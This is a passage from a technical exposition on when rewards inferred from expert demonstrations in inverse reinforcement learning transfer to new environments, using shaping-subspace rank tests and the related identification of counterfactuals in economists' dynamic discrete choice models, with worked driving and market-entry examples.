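All of this requires knowing the expert's policy exactly, because the formula takes the logarithm of each action probability. If the expert takes an action with probability 0.001, there is a 37 percent chance that the observer never sees it in 1,000 visits to the state. In that case, the estimated probability is zero and the estimated reward is minus infinity. If the observer sees the action twice instead of once, the estimated reward rises by λ log 2. Errors in the estimated transition law also affect the estimated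 reward. They are multiplied by v, so they matter more for rewards with large shaping terms.

A learned policy can therefore be close to the expert's while the reward is far off. Action probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 produce nearly the same behavior, but with λ = 1 the corresponding rewards differ by 6.9. The finite-sample guarantee that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 limits the average distance between the two policies over the states the expert visits, so it allows such errors.

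Restricting the rewards to bounded combinations of known features prevents infinite estimates. For such rewards, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the feature weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. However, this error measure barely counts changes in the weights that hardly affect the expert's behavior, and it ignores changes that don't affect it at all. Those same changes may alter the optimal policy in a new environment.

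## One source and one target: when the shaping subspaces coincide

Demonstrations from one entropy-regularized expert only narrow the reward down to the set r + U_P. Whether the remaining ambiguity can lead to suboptimal behavior in the target depends on the target's transition law P'. If the learner allows every state-action reward, and the agent in the target is also entropy-regularized and can reach every state, then comparing P and P' alone is enough to decide whether transfer is guaranteed.

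### The criterion

Take a consistent reward r + u, where r is the true reward and u lies in U_P. In the target, two rewards have the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by an element of U_P'. So r + u transfers if and only if u also belongs to U_P'. Every consistent reward transfers if and only if this holds for every u in U_P, that is, if

U_P ⊆ U_P'.

Both subspaces have dimension |S|, so one can contain the other only if they are equal. To check this numerically, one can put the two matrices side by side and compute the rank:

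rank[E − γP, E − γP'] = |S|.

This rank is the dimension of the space that the two subspaces span together. It equals |S| if they coincide and is larger otherwise. It never exceeds 2|S| − 1, because both subspaces contain the constants. For the light and heavy cars, the rank is 3, the maximum for two states.

Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for whether demonstrations from two experts are enough to learn a reward that transfers to a third environment. If both experts act in the same source environment, the test reduces to the equation above. They explain that the reward transfers if watching another expert in the target would not narrow down the reward any further. The test also allows the target to have its own discount factor γ', in which case the second block of the matrix becomes E − γ'P'.

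If the subspaces differ, almost every consistent reward fails to transfer. The rewards that do transfer form the set r + (U_P ∩ U_P'), which has a lower dimension than the set of all consistent rewards. An algorithm that picked a consistent reward at random from any continuous distribution would have probability zero of picking one that transfers.

The criterion stays the same if the agent in the target is an ordinary maximizer. Equal subspaces are still sufficient, because shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. To see that they are still necessary, suppose u lies in U_P but not in U_P'. Policies in the target then differ in their return under u, so a policy optimal for r cannot have both the highest and the lowest return under u. Adding a large enough positive or negative multiple of u to r therefore makes some other policy better, and the resulting reward is still consistent with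 the demonstrations.

### The condition for each action

The per-action version below and the examples based on it are independent derivations and do not come from the papers cited.

Let P_a be the square matrix of transition probabilities between states under action a. The matrix E − γP is then a stack of blocks I − γP_a, one for each action, where I is the identity matrix. The stacks for the source and the target have the same image exactly when one invertible matrix M turns the first into the second:

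I − γP'_a = (I − γP_a)M, with the same M for all actions a.

Shaping with v' in the target adds the same reward as shaping with Mv' in the source. For a single action the equation always has a solution, because I − γP_a is invertible. The condition requires the solution to be the same for all actions, since a shaping function depends only on the state. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice use an equivalent condition that compares each action with a reference action.

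Rearranging the equation shows which changes to the dynamics are harmless:

P'_a − P_a = (I − γP_a)K, where K = (I − M)/γ is also the same for all actions.

So the change must itself consist of shaping terms, meaning that for each next state, the vector of changes in the probability of reaching it from each state-action pair must lie in U_P. The rows of K sum to zero because probabilities must still add up to one, so K has |S|(|S| − 1) free entries. A transition law has |A| times as many. With at least two actions and two states, a randomly chosen change to the dynamics will therefore almost certainly break exact transfer.

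With the discount factor fixed at 0.9, demonstrations from a light car guarantee exact transfer only to another light car. To keep the guarantee, a change in the probability of being fast at the next step would have to equal a constant β plus α times the shaping term with v(slow) = 0 and v(fast) = 1. This gives β for easing when slow, β − 0.9α for pressing when slow, β + α for easing when fast and β + 0.1α for pressing when fast. Easing never leads to fast in the light car, so its probabilities can only rise, and pressing always does, so its probabilities can only fall. Therefore β ≥ 0, β ≤ 0.9α and β ≤ −0.1α. The first two inequalities require α ≥ 0, and the first and third require α ≤ 0, so α and β are both zero and the probabilities cannot change.

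### A van, a loaded van and swapped pedals

More random environments allow some harmless changes in the dynamics. Suppose the observer watches the driver of a van whose speed depends partly on traffic, with γ = 0.9 as before. The target could be the same van with a heavy load or with its two pedals swapped. The table lists the probability of being fast at the next step and the shaping term for v(slow) = 0 and v(fast) = 1. The shaping term is the current state's v minus 0.9 times that probability.

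| State and action | Probability, van | Probability, loaded van | Probability, swapped pedals | Shaping term, van | Shaping term, loaded van | Shaping term, swapped pedals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, ease | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.162 | −0.54 |
| slow, press | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.2 | −0.54 | −0.486 | −0.18 |
| fast, ease | 0.4 | 0.471 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.576 | 0.28 |
| fast, press | 0.8 | 0.831 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.252 | 0.64 |

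With two states, every shaping term is a constant plus w times the listed one, where w = v(fast) − v(slow). The loaded van's listed term is 0.9 times the empty van's in every row, so the two shaping subspaces are the same plane, the rank is 2, and every consistent reward transfers exactly. The matrix M leaves constants unchanged and multiplies by 0.9 the function that is 1 in the fast state and 0 in the slow state.

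A driver who gets a reward of 1 for each fast step, with λ = 1, behaves the same in both vans. Pressing raises the probability of being fast by 0.4 in the empty van and by 0.36 in the loaded one. But the loaded van tends to stay fast for longer, so its fast state is worth 1.36 more than its slow state, compared with 1.22 more in the empty van. The differences cancel, since 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.22 and 0.9 × 0.36 × 1.36 both equal 0.44. The log-odds of pressing are therefore 0.44 in either van, and the driver presses 61 percent of the time.

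One of the consistent rewards is λ log π, under which the expert's policy π is optimal in every environment for any agent with the expert's temperature. When the criterion holds, all consistent rewards transfer, including this one, so π must be optimal in the target. With one expert and an unrestricted reward class, exact transfer is therefore guaranteed only where copying the expert would work just as well. Inferring a reward becomes useful again if the target agent has a different temperature or no entropy bonus. Its optimal policy may then differ from π, but it is still the same under all consistent rewards.

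The rank test requires exact probabilities. The last two probabilities for the loaded van are exactly 106/225 and 187/225, and rounding them to 0.471 and 0.831 makes the rank 3. This error would mislead the driver only if the shaping term were very large. With the rounded values, shaping of size w amounts to target shaping plus a penalty of w/9,000 for each fast step, so the driver's preference for speed reverses only when w exceeds 9,000. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small perturbations when the observer has to estimate the transition law. Subspaces that coincide under the true law will almost never coincide under the estimated one.

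With swapped pedals, the transfer fails in a way that matters at ordinary reward sizes. Subtracting the last column of the table from the van's shaping term leaves 0.36 for easing and −0.36 for pressing, in both states. So if the learned reward contains van shaping of size w, the target agent sees a harmless shaping term plus

- a bonus of 0.36w for easing, and
- a penalty of 0.36w for pressing.

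In this target, the true reward makes the driver ease 61 percent of the time, because easing now leads to speed. A consistent reward with w = −5 assigns 0.9 to easing and 2.7 to pressing when slow, and −2.2 to easing and −0.4 to pressing when fast. This reward reproduces the expert exactly in the original van but makes the driver press 96 percent of the time when the pedals are swapped. An ordinary maximizer of this reward would always press and, starting slow, would collect 2.2 units of true reward in total instead of 6.6.

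### Idle steps and the discount factor

A large change in the dynamics can also leave the shaping subspace intact if the discount factor changes with it. Suppose that at each step the target stays in its current state with probability q, whatever the agent does, and otherwise moves as the source would. Then P'_a = qI + (1 − q)P_a, and collecting terms gives

I − γ'P'_a = (1 − γ'q) [ I − δP_a ], where δ = γ'(1 − q)/(1 − γ'q).

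If δ equals the source's discount factor γ, the target's blocks are the source's blocks multiplied by a single number, and the subspaces coincide. Solving for the target's discount factor gives

γ' = γ / (1 − q(1 − γ)).

The number δ is the expected discount accumulated up to the next real move. The formula therefore raises the per-step discount factor just enough that the idle steps add no extra discounting.

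The heavy car is a light car with idle steps, where q = 0.5. The matching discount factor is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. This is close to the square root of 0.9, the discount factor for a step half as long.

The learned reward with w = 20 made the heavy car's driver press 31 percent of the time, but with this discount factor it transfers exactly. It still subtracts 18 for pressing, but the fast state is now worth 39.9 more than the slow state, and half of that, discounted by 0.947, is 18.9. Pressing therefore has a net advantage of 0.9, as in the light car, and the driver presses 71 percent of the time. The true reward gives the same policy. Transfer failed earlier because the discount factor stayed at 0.9 while the car became slower to respond.

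Neither change works alone. With idle steps and an unchanged discount factor, the equation for M becomes

M = (1 − q)I + q(1 − γ)(I − γP_a)⁻¹,

which is the same for all actions only if all actions have the same effect. Changing only the discount factor leads to a similar formula and the same conclusion. An observer who learns a reward from a patient expert therefore has no guarantee that it will produce the right policy for an impatient agent, even in an identical environment.

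### Transfer to all nearby laws

Closeness between the source and target dynamics does not by itself guarantee exact transfer. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that one expert and an unrestricted reward class are never enough to guarantee it for all transition laws near the source, however small the neighborhood. Rolland and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that the target should not differ too much from the observed environments.

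Their theorem assumes that the regularizer is strictly convex and steep, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that some policy visits every state-action pair. It also covers safety constraints. Without them, the result is that, for any ε > 0, every consistent reward transfers exactly to all transition laws within distance ε of the source law P if and only if every consistent reward equals the true one plus a constant.

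Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal behavior under any law, so only one direction needs a proof. Suppose a consistent reward r + u transfers to every law in the neighborhood. By the criterion, u must lie in the shaping subspace of each of these laws, so it is enough to find two whose subspaces share only the constants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first construct such a pair without requiring it to be close to the source. They number the states from 1 to |S|. Under the first law, one action leaves the state as it is, and another moves the agent to the next state in the list, or keeps it in the last state once it is there. The second law exchanges the effects of these two actions. Let D be the transition matrix of the moving action, and suppose that some reward term is a shaping term under both laws, with function x under the first and y under the second. The two actions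 then give two equations:

(1 − γ)x = (I − γD)y

(I − γD)x = (1 − γ)y

Adding them and collecting terms gives (2 − γ)(x − y) = γD(x − y). Each entry of D(x − y) is an entry of x − y, so at the state where |x − y| is largest, the right-hand side is at most γ times that maximum in absolute value. Because γ is smaller than 2 − γ, the maximum must be zero, and x = y. The first equation then reduces to x = Dx, so x has the same value in each state as in the next. Therefore x is constant, and so is the shared reward term. Further actions would only add equations, so this conclusion would still hold.

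The last step brings the pair close to the source by replacing each of the two laws with a mixture, (1 − τ) times the source law plus τ times the constructed law. Two shaping subspaces share only the constants exactly when their combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which means that some square block with 2|S| − 1 rows has a nonzero determinant. Such a block exists at τ = 1. Its determinant is a polynomial in τ that is nonzero at τ = 1, so it has finitely many roots and is nonzero for some arbitrarily small τ > 0. With τ small enough, both mixtures lie inside the neighborhood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also check that some policy still visits every state-action pair after a small enough change, so the criterion still applies.

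The negative result for one expert follows from counting dimensions, since U_P has dimension |S| and the constants have dimension 1. If there is more than one state, some consistent rewards differ from the true one by more than a constant, and for each of these, every neighborhood contains a transition law under which it fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) summarize this by saying that a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to any neighborhood unless the reward class has a lower dimension. Without that restriction, a learned reward transfers exactly to a whole neighborhood only if it happens to match the true reward up to a constant.

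The mixing argument works from any starting pair of transition laws, so arbitrarily close to any pair there is another whose shaping subspaces share only the constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour were the first to prove this. Rolland and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in simulations with random transition laws on 18 states and 5 actions, where the rank was 35, the maximum, in all 100 trials. Two experts with such laws together identify the reward up to a constant, but with one expert and one target, the result means that a typical target is the worst case for transfer that the theory allows.

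The proof applies only to rewards on state-action pairs. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, rewards that also depend on the next state would require a modified argument because they have additional ambiguity.

The van shows how a very small change can defeat exact transfer. Suppose that its pedals are swapped at random on a small share τ of all steps. Van shaping of size w then leaves a bonus of 0.36τw for easing and an equal penalty for pressing. The true reward still favors pressing, but a large enough w overturns this for any positive τ:

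| Share of steps with swapped pedals | Pressing, true reward | Pressing, learned reward with w = 20 | Size of w above which the driver mostly eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 25% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 61% | 57% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 60% | 609 |

The theorem applies to every row because demonstrations put no limit on w. But for a fixed w, the error shrinks as the target approaches the source. Villin and colleagues describe transfer as reliable when the largest principal angle between the two shaping subspaces is small enough.

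## Counterfactual prediction in dynamic discrete choice models

Economists studied which predictions remain valid when the transition law changes several years before researchers in inverse reinforcement learning did. They estimate dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person or firm repeatedly picks one of a few actions with the future in mind, and use them to predict behavior under a different policy. They call such a prediction a counterfactual and say it is identified if every payoff function consistent with the data gives the same answer. When only the transition law changes, identification means that every consistent reward transfers exactly.

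### Rust's model

The standard example comes from John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. In each period, the decision maker looks at a bus's mileage and either replaces the engine or keeps it. Replacing the engine costs money now but resets the mileage, while an older engine may cost more to run. The same mileage does not always lead to the same decision, so the model adds a random shock ε(a) to the payoff of each action. The decision maker sees the shocks before choosing, but the analyst never observes them.

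The decision maker picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, which gives two simple formulas:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b))

E max [Q(s,a) + ε(a)] = log Σ exp(Q(s,b)) + κ

Both sums run over actions b, and κ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The formulas are the softmax and the log-sum-exp of an entropy-regularized expert with temperature λ = 1. κ acts like a constant reward and does not affect choices, so the results for regularized experts also hold for Rust's model.

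The interpretation is different because Rust's decision maker never randomizes. The entropy bonus equals, up to κ, the average shock that comes with the chosen action. If the shocks are real costs and benefits, transfer regret with the entropy term is the decision maker's actual loss.

### The free payoffs and the habit of setting them to zero

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the choices leave one payoff per state free, the same ambiguity that Cao and colleagues later found for entropy-regularized experts. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, put their result in a convenient form. Let r_a and π_a be the vectors of payoffs and choice probabilities for action a, with one entry per state, and pick any action J as a reference. With λ = 1, the soft Bellman equation gives r_a = log π_a + (I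 − γP_a)V for every action. Solving the equation for J for V and inserting the result into the others gives

r_a − log π_a = B_a (r_J − log π_J), where B_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

The observer knows B_a and all the choice probabilities, so any guess for r_J produces a complete set of payoffs that fits the data.

Many applied papers identify the payoffs by setting r_J to zero in every state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any other restrictions that identify the payoffs also assume particular values for r_J. Economists call this a normalization, and in a one-time choice it often is one, because behavior depends only on payoff differences between actions. In a dynamic problem, it is an assumption about how the payoff of J varies across states. For easing in the light car, setting r_J to zero selects the reward with w = −1, which reproduces the source policy.

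The same problem affects studies of firms that enter and leave a market. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that the usual data cannot separate three parts of a firm's profit: the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating, and the scrap value received on leaving. Most of the studies it cites set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero, usually without data to support the choice. In shipping, where ship and demolition prices are available, Kalouptsidi found that scrap values vary greatly.

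### When a change of transitions is identified

Suppose now that the transition law changes from P to P' and payoffs stay the same. Let π' be the new choice probabilities and B'_a the new matrices. The equation for the payoffs holds in both environments, and eliminating r_a gives

log π'_a − B'_a log π'_J = log π_a − B_a log π_J + (B_a − B'_a) r_J.

The left-hand side, taken over all actions, determines π' uniquely. On the right, the observer knows everything except r_J, which can be any vector. The prediction is therefore independent of r_J exactly when

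(I − γP'_a)(I − γP'_J)⁻¹ = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ for every action a.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this result to two 2014 papers, one by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and the other by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang. They also report that Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller extended it in 2020 from two actions to any finite number, and also to environments that change over time and to data that cover only a short period.

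The condition holds exactly when the two transition laws have the same shaping subspace. A shaping term consists of one block (I − γP_a)v per action. Let y = (I − γP_J)v be the block for the reference action J. Since I − γP_J is invertible, y can be any vector, and the block for action a is B_a y. So U_P consists of the rewards that, for some vector y, equal y for action J and B_a y for every other action a. If two transition laws have the same matrices B_a, they therefore have the same shaping subspace. Conversely, if their shaping subspaces are equal, then B_a y = B'_a y for every y, so the matrices are equal.

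For the van, with easing as the reference action and the states in the order slow, fast, the matrix for pressing is

| Environment | First row of B | Second row of B |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 1.44, −0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Loaded van | 1.44, −0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Swapped pedals | 0.56, 0.44 | −0.44, 1.44 |

The second column shows how the payoffs of pressing must change if the observer raises the assumed payoff of easing when fast by 1. The van driver's behavior stays the same only if the payoff of pressing falls by 0.44 when slow and rises by 0.56 when fast. The loaded van requires the same adjustment. With swapped pedals, the payoff of pressing would have to rise by 0.44 when slow and by 1.44 when fast, so the original van's adjustment would change the driver's behavior.

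A model can predict the driver's choices correctly and still misestimate the change in the driver's welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a separate condition for welfare, which a change in transitions alone cannot meet without further knowledge of the payoffs. For example, a shaping term of size w raises the value of the fast state by w in the empty van but by w/0.9 in the loaded one. With w = 20, the estimated effect of the load on a driver who starts fast is therefore off by 2.2 units, even though the predicted choices are exactly right.

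### Added payoffs

Changing the payoffs by a known amount is much easier to analyze. Suppose a policy adds g_a to the payoffs of each action and leaves the transition law alone. The free payoffs then cancel:

log π'_a − B_a log π'_J = log π_a − B_a log π_J + g_a − B_a g_J.

If the light car's driver pays a toll of 0.5 per pedal press, the share of pressing falls from 71 to 60 percent. The true reward and the reward with w = 20 both predict this fall, as would any normalization. The effect on the driver's welfare is also identified. College tuition subsidies are a typical counterfactual of this kind.

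The analyst must know the size of the change in advance. The size of a 10 percent cut in a cost depends on the level of that cost, which the analyst may not be able to infer from the choices. In his study, Rust varies the cost of a new engine to predict how demand for replacements changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a percentage change in this cost is not identified without further assumptions, such as Rust's assumptions that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that running a new engine costs nothing.

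Their general theorem covers nearly any change in the model, including new sets of states and actions. If each action's new payoffs h_a depend only on that action's old payoffs, the condition is

(∂h_a/∂r_a) B_a = B'_a (∂h_J/∂r_J) for every action a and all payoffs consistent with the data.

For a pure change of transitions, both derivatives are the identity, so the condition becomes B_a = B'_a. For added payoffs, B_a and B'_a are also equal, so the condition always holds. The proof uses the implicit function theorem to solve for the new choice probabilities, then finds when their derivative with respect to r_J is zero. Only three kinds of affine change to payoffs are identified under every transition law: adding known amounts, multiplying all payoffs by the same number, and adding the same number everywhere.

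### A firm with the wrong scrap value

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested two normalizations on a simulated firm whose payoffs they knew. In each period the firm is active or inactive, and demand is high, medium or low. The discount factor is 0.95, entry costs 9, the fixed cost is 5.5 and the scrap value is 10. They computed the firm's true choice probabilities and estimated its payoffs from them twice, once assuming a scrap value of zero and once assuming a fixed cost of zero.

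The first assumption gave an entry cost of −0.5, as if firms were paid to enter. Without a scrap value, entry has to be attractive in itself to explain why firms enter. The second assumption gave an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both sets of estimates fit the data perfectly, and they differ from the true values by shaping terms. The potential v is zero for a firm that was inactive in the previous period. For a firm that was active, it is −10 under the first assumption and 110 under the second.

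The table shows how often an inactive firm enters when demand is low. The last row is a new calculation that uses the same parameters as the paper, and the other rows are the paper's results.

| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost cut by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
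| All demand levels equally likely each period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Active firms lose their license with probability 10% | 56% | 72% | below 0.01% |

Under the firm's true payoffs, a 10 percent cut is a cut of 0.9. An analyst who assumed a zero scrap value would instead take 10 percent of −0.5, turning the subsidy into a small tax. The firm's value would appear to fall by 0.3, when it actually rises by 5.5. If the analyst instead assumed a fixed cost of zero, the same subsidy would appear to be worth 89.8, because the firm could profit from repeatedly entering and leaving.

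All three models give the same prediction when the way demand evolves changes, even though this is a change of transitions, because the payoffs are restricted. The unknown costs depend on whether the firm was active but not on demand, and the analyst knows the profits that do depend on demand. The remaining shaping terms therefore involve only the firm's own status, whose transitions stay the same. Kalouptsidi and colleagues argue that most studies that change transitions rely on restrictions of this kind, so their predictions are identified if the restrictions are true. The argument fails for a variable that affects the unknown costs. For example, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki note that land prices can affect all three costs, so the effect of a change in how land prices move is not identified.

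The last row changes the transitions of the firm's status so that an active firm keeps its license only 90 percent of the time. A firm that loses its license gets no scrap value and must pay the entry cost again to return. The shaping terms in the estimates were calculated as if an active firm were certain to keep its status. With the new transitions, they leave a bonus of 0.95 for each active period under the first assumption and a penalty of 10.45 under the second. The first analyst therefore predicts almost no effect on entry, and the second predicts that entry stops.

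Better data can replace the normalization. In a study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure the value function V, which the observed choices do not determine. They first followed an earlier study in setting part of the payoff of not planting crops to zero, but the prices led them to reject this assumption. Both versions of the model gave a long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns of 0.57, but for an increase in replanting costs meant to resemble a fertilizer tax, the model predicted more cropland with the zero payoffs and less with the resale prices.

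### Bounds on predictions that are not identified

An analyst without such data can still work out which predictions are possible. For the heavy car, the log-odds of pressing are about 0.082(10 − w). Observing the light car's driver gives no information about w, so without further assumptions, any share of pressing between 0 and 100 percent is possible. If the analyst assumes that pressing the pedal has an immediate cost between 0 and 1, perhaps for fuel, then w must lie between 0 and 1.11, because this cost is 0.9w. The driver must then press between 67 and 69 percent of the time. This rough assumption about one payoff is enough for a precise prediction, although it doesn't identify the reward.

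Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in general in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They prove that the possible choice probabilities form a connected set whose dimension follows from the rank of a known matrix. When only the transitions change and payoffs are unrestricted, the equation for π' shows that this dimension is the rank of the matrices B_a − B'_a stacked vertically, which equals the rank of [E − γP, E − γP'] minus |S|. For the light and heavy cars this is 3 − 2 = 1, so the possible predictions form a curve parameterized by w.

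If the quantity of interest is a single number, such as average welfare, its possible values form an interval under mild conditions. Constrained minimization and maximization give the two ends. The analyst can add assumptions, such as positive entry costs or profits that rise with demand, and see how far each one narrows the interval. Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply the method to an earlier study of export subsidies that found that subsidizing export revenue brings the highest net return and subsidizing entry the lowest. The ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, provided scrap values are the same in every state. If they can vary, entry subsidies may bring the highest net return.

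All of these bounds assume that the distribution of the shocks is known. Norets and Tang dropped that assumption for choices between two actions and derived the set of choice probabilities that remain possible. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) lets the distribution vary within a chosen distance of the assumed one and computes the smallest and largest predictions. Even some identified predictions depend on the distribution. The 60 percent for the driver who pays a toll assumes extreme value shocks, and another distribution could give a different number. But if only the transitions change and the change meets the condition on B_a, the driver's choice probabilities stay the same under any shock distribution, as long as the change doesn't affect that distribution.

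## Several source environments: rank and subspace conditions

The learned reward with w = 20 fits the light car's driver but not the heavy car's, so an observer who watches both drivers and knows that they share a reward can rule it out. Under every reward that fits the light car's driver, the log-odds of pressing in the heavy car are about 0.082(10 − w). The observer sees the heavy car's driver press 69 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.82, so w must be zero and only a constant remains unknown.

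More generally, suppose two entropy-regularized experts have the same true reward r, but one acts under transition law P₁ with discount factor γ₁ and the other under P₂ with γ₂. Let U₁ and U₂ be the shaping subspaces of the two environments. The rewards consistent with both experts are

r + (U₁ ∩ U₂).

The second expert helps to the extent that U₂ does not contain all of U₁. Experts who differ only in temperature add nothing, because the shaping subspace does not depend on λ.

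### Value-distinguishing pairs and the rank test

Cao and colleagues call two decision problems with the same states and actions "value-distinguishing" if the equation

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s') for all s and a

holds only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. If one of them is constant, so is the other. Each side of the equation is a shaping term, so the definition requires U₁ and U₂ to share only the constants. Their theorem states that a reward consistent with both experts then either does not exist or is identified up to a constant.

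Rolland and colleagues turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. Each expert's policy expresses the reward through that expert's unknown value function. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal:

(E − γ₁P₁)V₁ − (E − γ₂P₂)V₂ = λ log π₂ − λ log π₁.

This is a system of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, and solving it for V₁ gives the reward. The solution is unique except for pairs (v₁, v₂) that the left-hand side sends to zero, which form its kernel. Such a pair satisfies (E − γ₁P₁)v₁ = (E − γ₂P₂)v₂, so it produces one reward term that lies in both shaping subspaces. Different pairs produce different terms, so the kernel has the same dimension as U₁ ∩ U₂, and

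rank[E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2|S| − dim(U₁ ∩ U₂).

The intersection always contains the constants, so the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1.

With two states the required rank is 3. Each shaping subspace is then a plane through the line of constants, and two such planes either coincide or share only that line, so a second expert reveals everything or nothing:

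| Two experts | Rank | Is the reward identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Light car and heavy car, γ = 0.9 | 3 | yes |
| Light car with γ = 0.9 and with γ = 0.5 | 3 | yes |
| Van and van with swapped pedals, γ = 0.9 | 3 | yes |
| Van and loaded van, γ = 0.9 | 2 | no |
| Light car with γ = 0.9 and heavy car with γ ≈ 0.947 | 2 | no |

The last two rows show that environments can differ visibly and still give the observer the same information. Villin and colleagues note that these theorems don't cover how to choose the environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The two experts can be the same person. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time, as long as the person adapts to each change and keeps the same reward.

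A second expert also makes the model testable. Some reward always fits a single policy, but two policies contain 2|S|(|A| − 1) numbers, and a reward has only |S||A| − 1 up to a constant. For the two cars, the policies contain four numbers and the reward has three. Every reward that fits the light car's driver predicts that the heavy car's driver presses with the same probability in both states, so a heavy car's driver who presses more often when slow cannot have the same reward. The test does not catch every mistake, since an observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.5 for both drivers can still fit them perfectly with a reward that assigns 0.65 to the act of pressing.

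Rolland and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly convex regularizers, for which only the right-hand side of the linear system changes. Their argument recovers the reward from the regularizer's gradient, so it works only if the experts give every action positive probability. Strong convexity alone does not ensure this, since the driver with the squared penalty always pressed the pedal.

### Transfer without full identification

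An observer with a particular target in mind may not need the whole reward. Take a reward r + u that fits both experts, so that u lies in U₁ ∩ U₂. As with a single source, it transfers to a target with shaping subspace U₃ if and only if u also lies in U₃. Transfer is therefore guaranteed exactly when

U₁ ∩ U₂ ⊆ U₃.

Rolland and colleagues state this condition in terms of ranks. Let A₂ be the matrix of the linear system for the two experts. Let A₃ be the matrix for three experts, with the target added as if someone had demonstrated there too. It has 3|S| columns, and its equations compare expert 1 with each of the others. The theorem says that the two sources generalize to the target if and only if

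rank A₂ = rank A₃ − |S|.

Comparing kernel dimensions shows that the two conditions are equivalent. The kernel of A₂ has dimension 2|S| − rank A₂, which is the dimension of U₁ ∩ U₂. The kernel of A₃ consists of triples (v₁, v₂, v₃) that produce the same shaping term, so its dimension, 3|S| − rank A₃, is that of U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃. The rank equation makes these dimensions equal. Since the triple intersection lies inside U₁ ∩ U₂, the two subspaces are equal, so U₃ contains U₁ ∩ U₂.

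For K sources, the same argument gives

rank A_K = K|S| − dim(U₁ ∩ … ∩ U_K).

The reward is identified up to a constant if this rank is K|S| − 1. It transfers to a target if the target's shaping subspace contains the intersection, or equivalently if adding the target raises the rank by exactly |S|.

Adding weather to the driving task gives an example of partial identification. Suppose it rains with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever the driver does, and rain has no effect on the car. The task now has four states. The observer watches drivers of the light car and the heavy car in this weather, and the true reward is still 1 for each fast step. Another possible reward is 1 + b for a fast step in the rain and 1 − b for a fast step on a dry road. Because the next step is equally likely to be rainy or dry, a future fast step has an expected reward of 1 for any b, and the observer cannot infer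 b from either driver's behavior. The rank of A₂ is 5, but full identification would require 7.

The missing information does not matter if the target is a car with swapped pedals in the same weather, because adding this target raises the rank from 5 to 9, an increase of exactly |S|. The condition fails if the target is a light car in a drier place, where it rains 30 percent of the time, because adding this target raises the rank to 10. A future fast step there is worth 1 − 0.4b on average. With b = 5 that is −1, and the driver presses 29 percent of the time instead of 71 percent. A third expert in the drier place would determine b.

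Linearly independent transition matrices do not guarantee transfer, although *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2022 theorem, apparently this one, as showing that they do. The van and the loaded van have linearly independent transition matrices but the same shaping subspace, so observing both drivers does not guarantee transfer to the van with swapped pedals.

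### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Even after a third expert has determined b, the observer does not know whether the driver simply likes rain, and adding more experts cannot settle this. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified, even up to a constant, if some state variable is exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value. This holds even if the variable affects everything else and evolves differently for each expert.

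To see why, let e be the exogenous variable, and let Q_k contain its transition probabilities in environment k. For any bonus b(e) that depends only on e, the function v_k = (I − γ_k Q_k)⁻¹ b also depends only on e, and its shaping term in environment k is b. The bonus therefore lies in every expert's shaping subspace. If e has m possible values, at least m dimensions of ambiguity remain, however many experts the observer watches.

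This impossibility applies to a large share of practical models, since market prices, weather and customer demand are commonly modeled as exogenous. As with the wind on the grid, the bonus does no harm in a target where the variable is still exogenous. Rolland and colleagues therefore turned from identification to the weaker requirement of transfer.

### Experts who differ only in their discount factor

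Suppose that both experts act in the same environment, but one is more patient. If a shaping term belongs to both experts' subspaces, rearranging the equation for it gives

v₁ − v₂ = P_a(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) for every action a.

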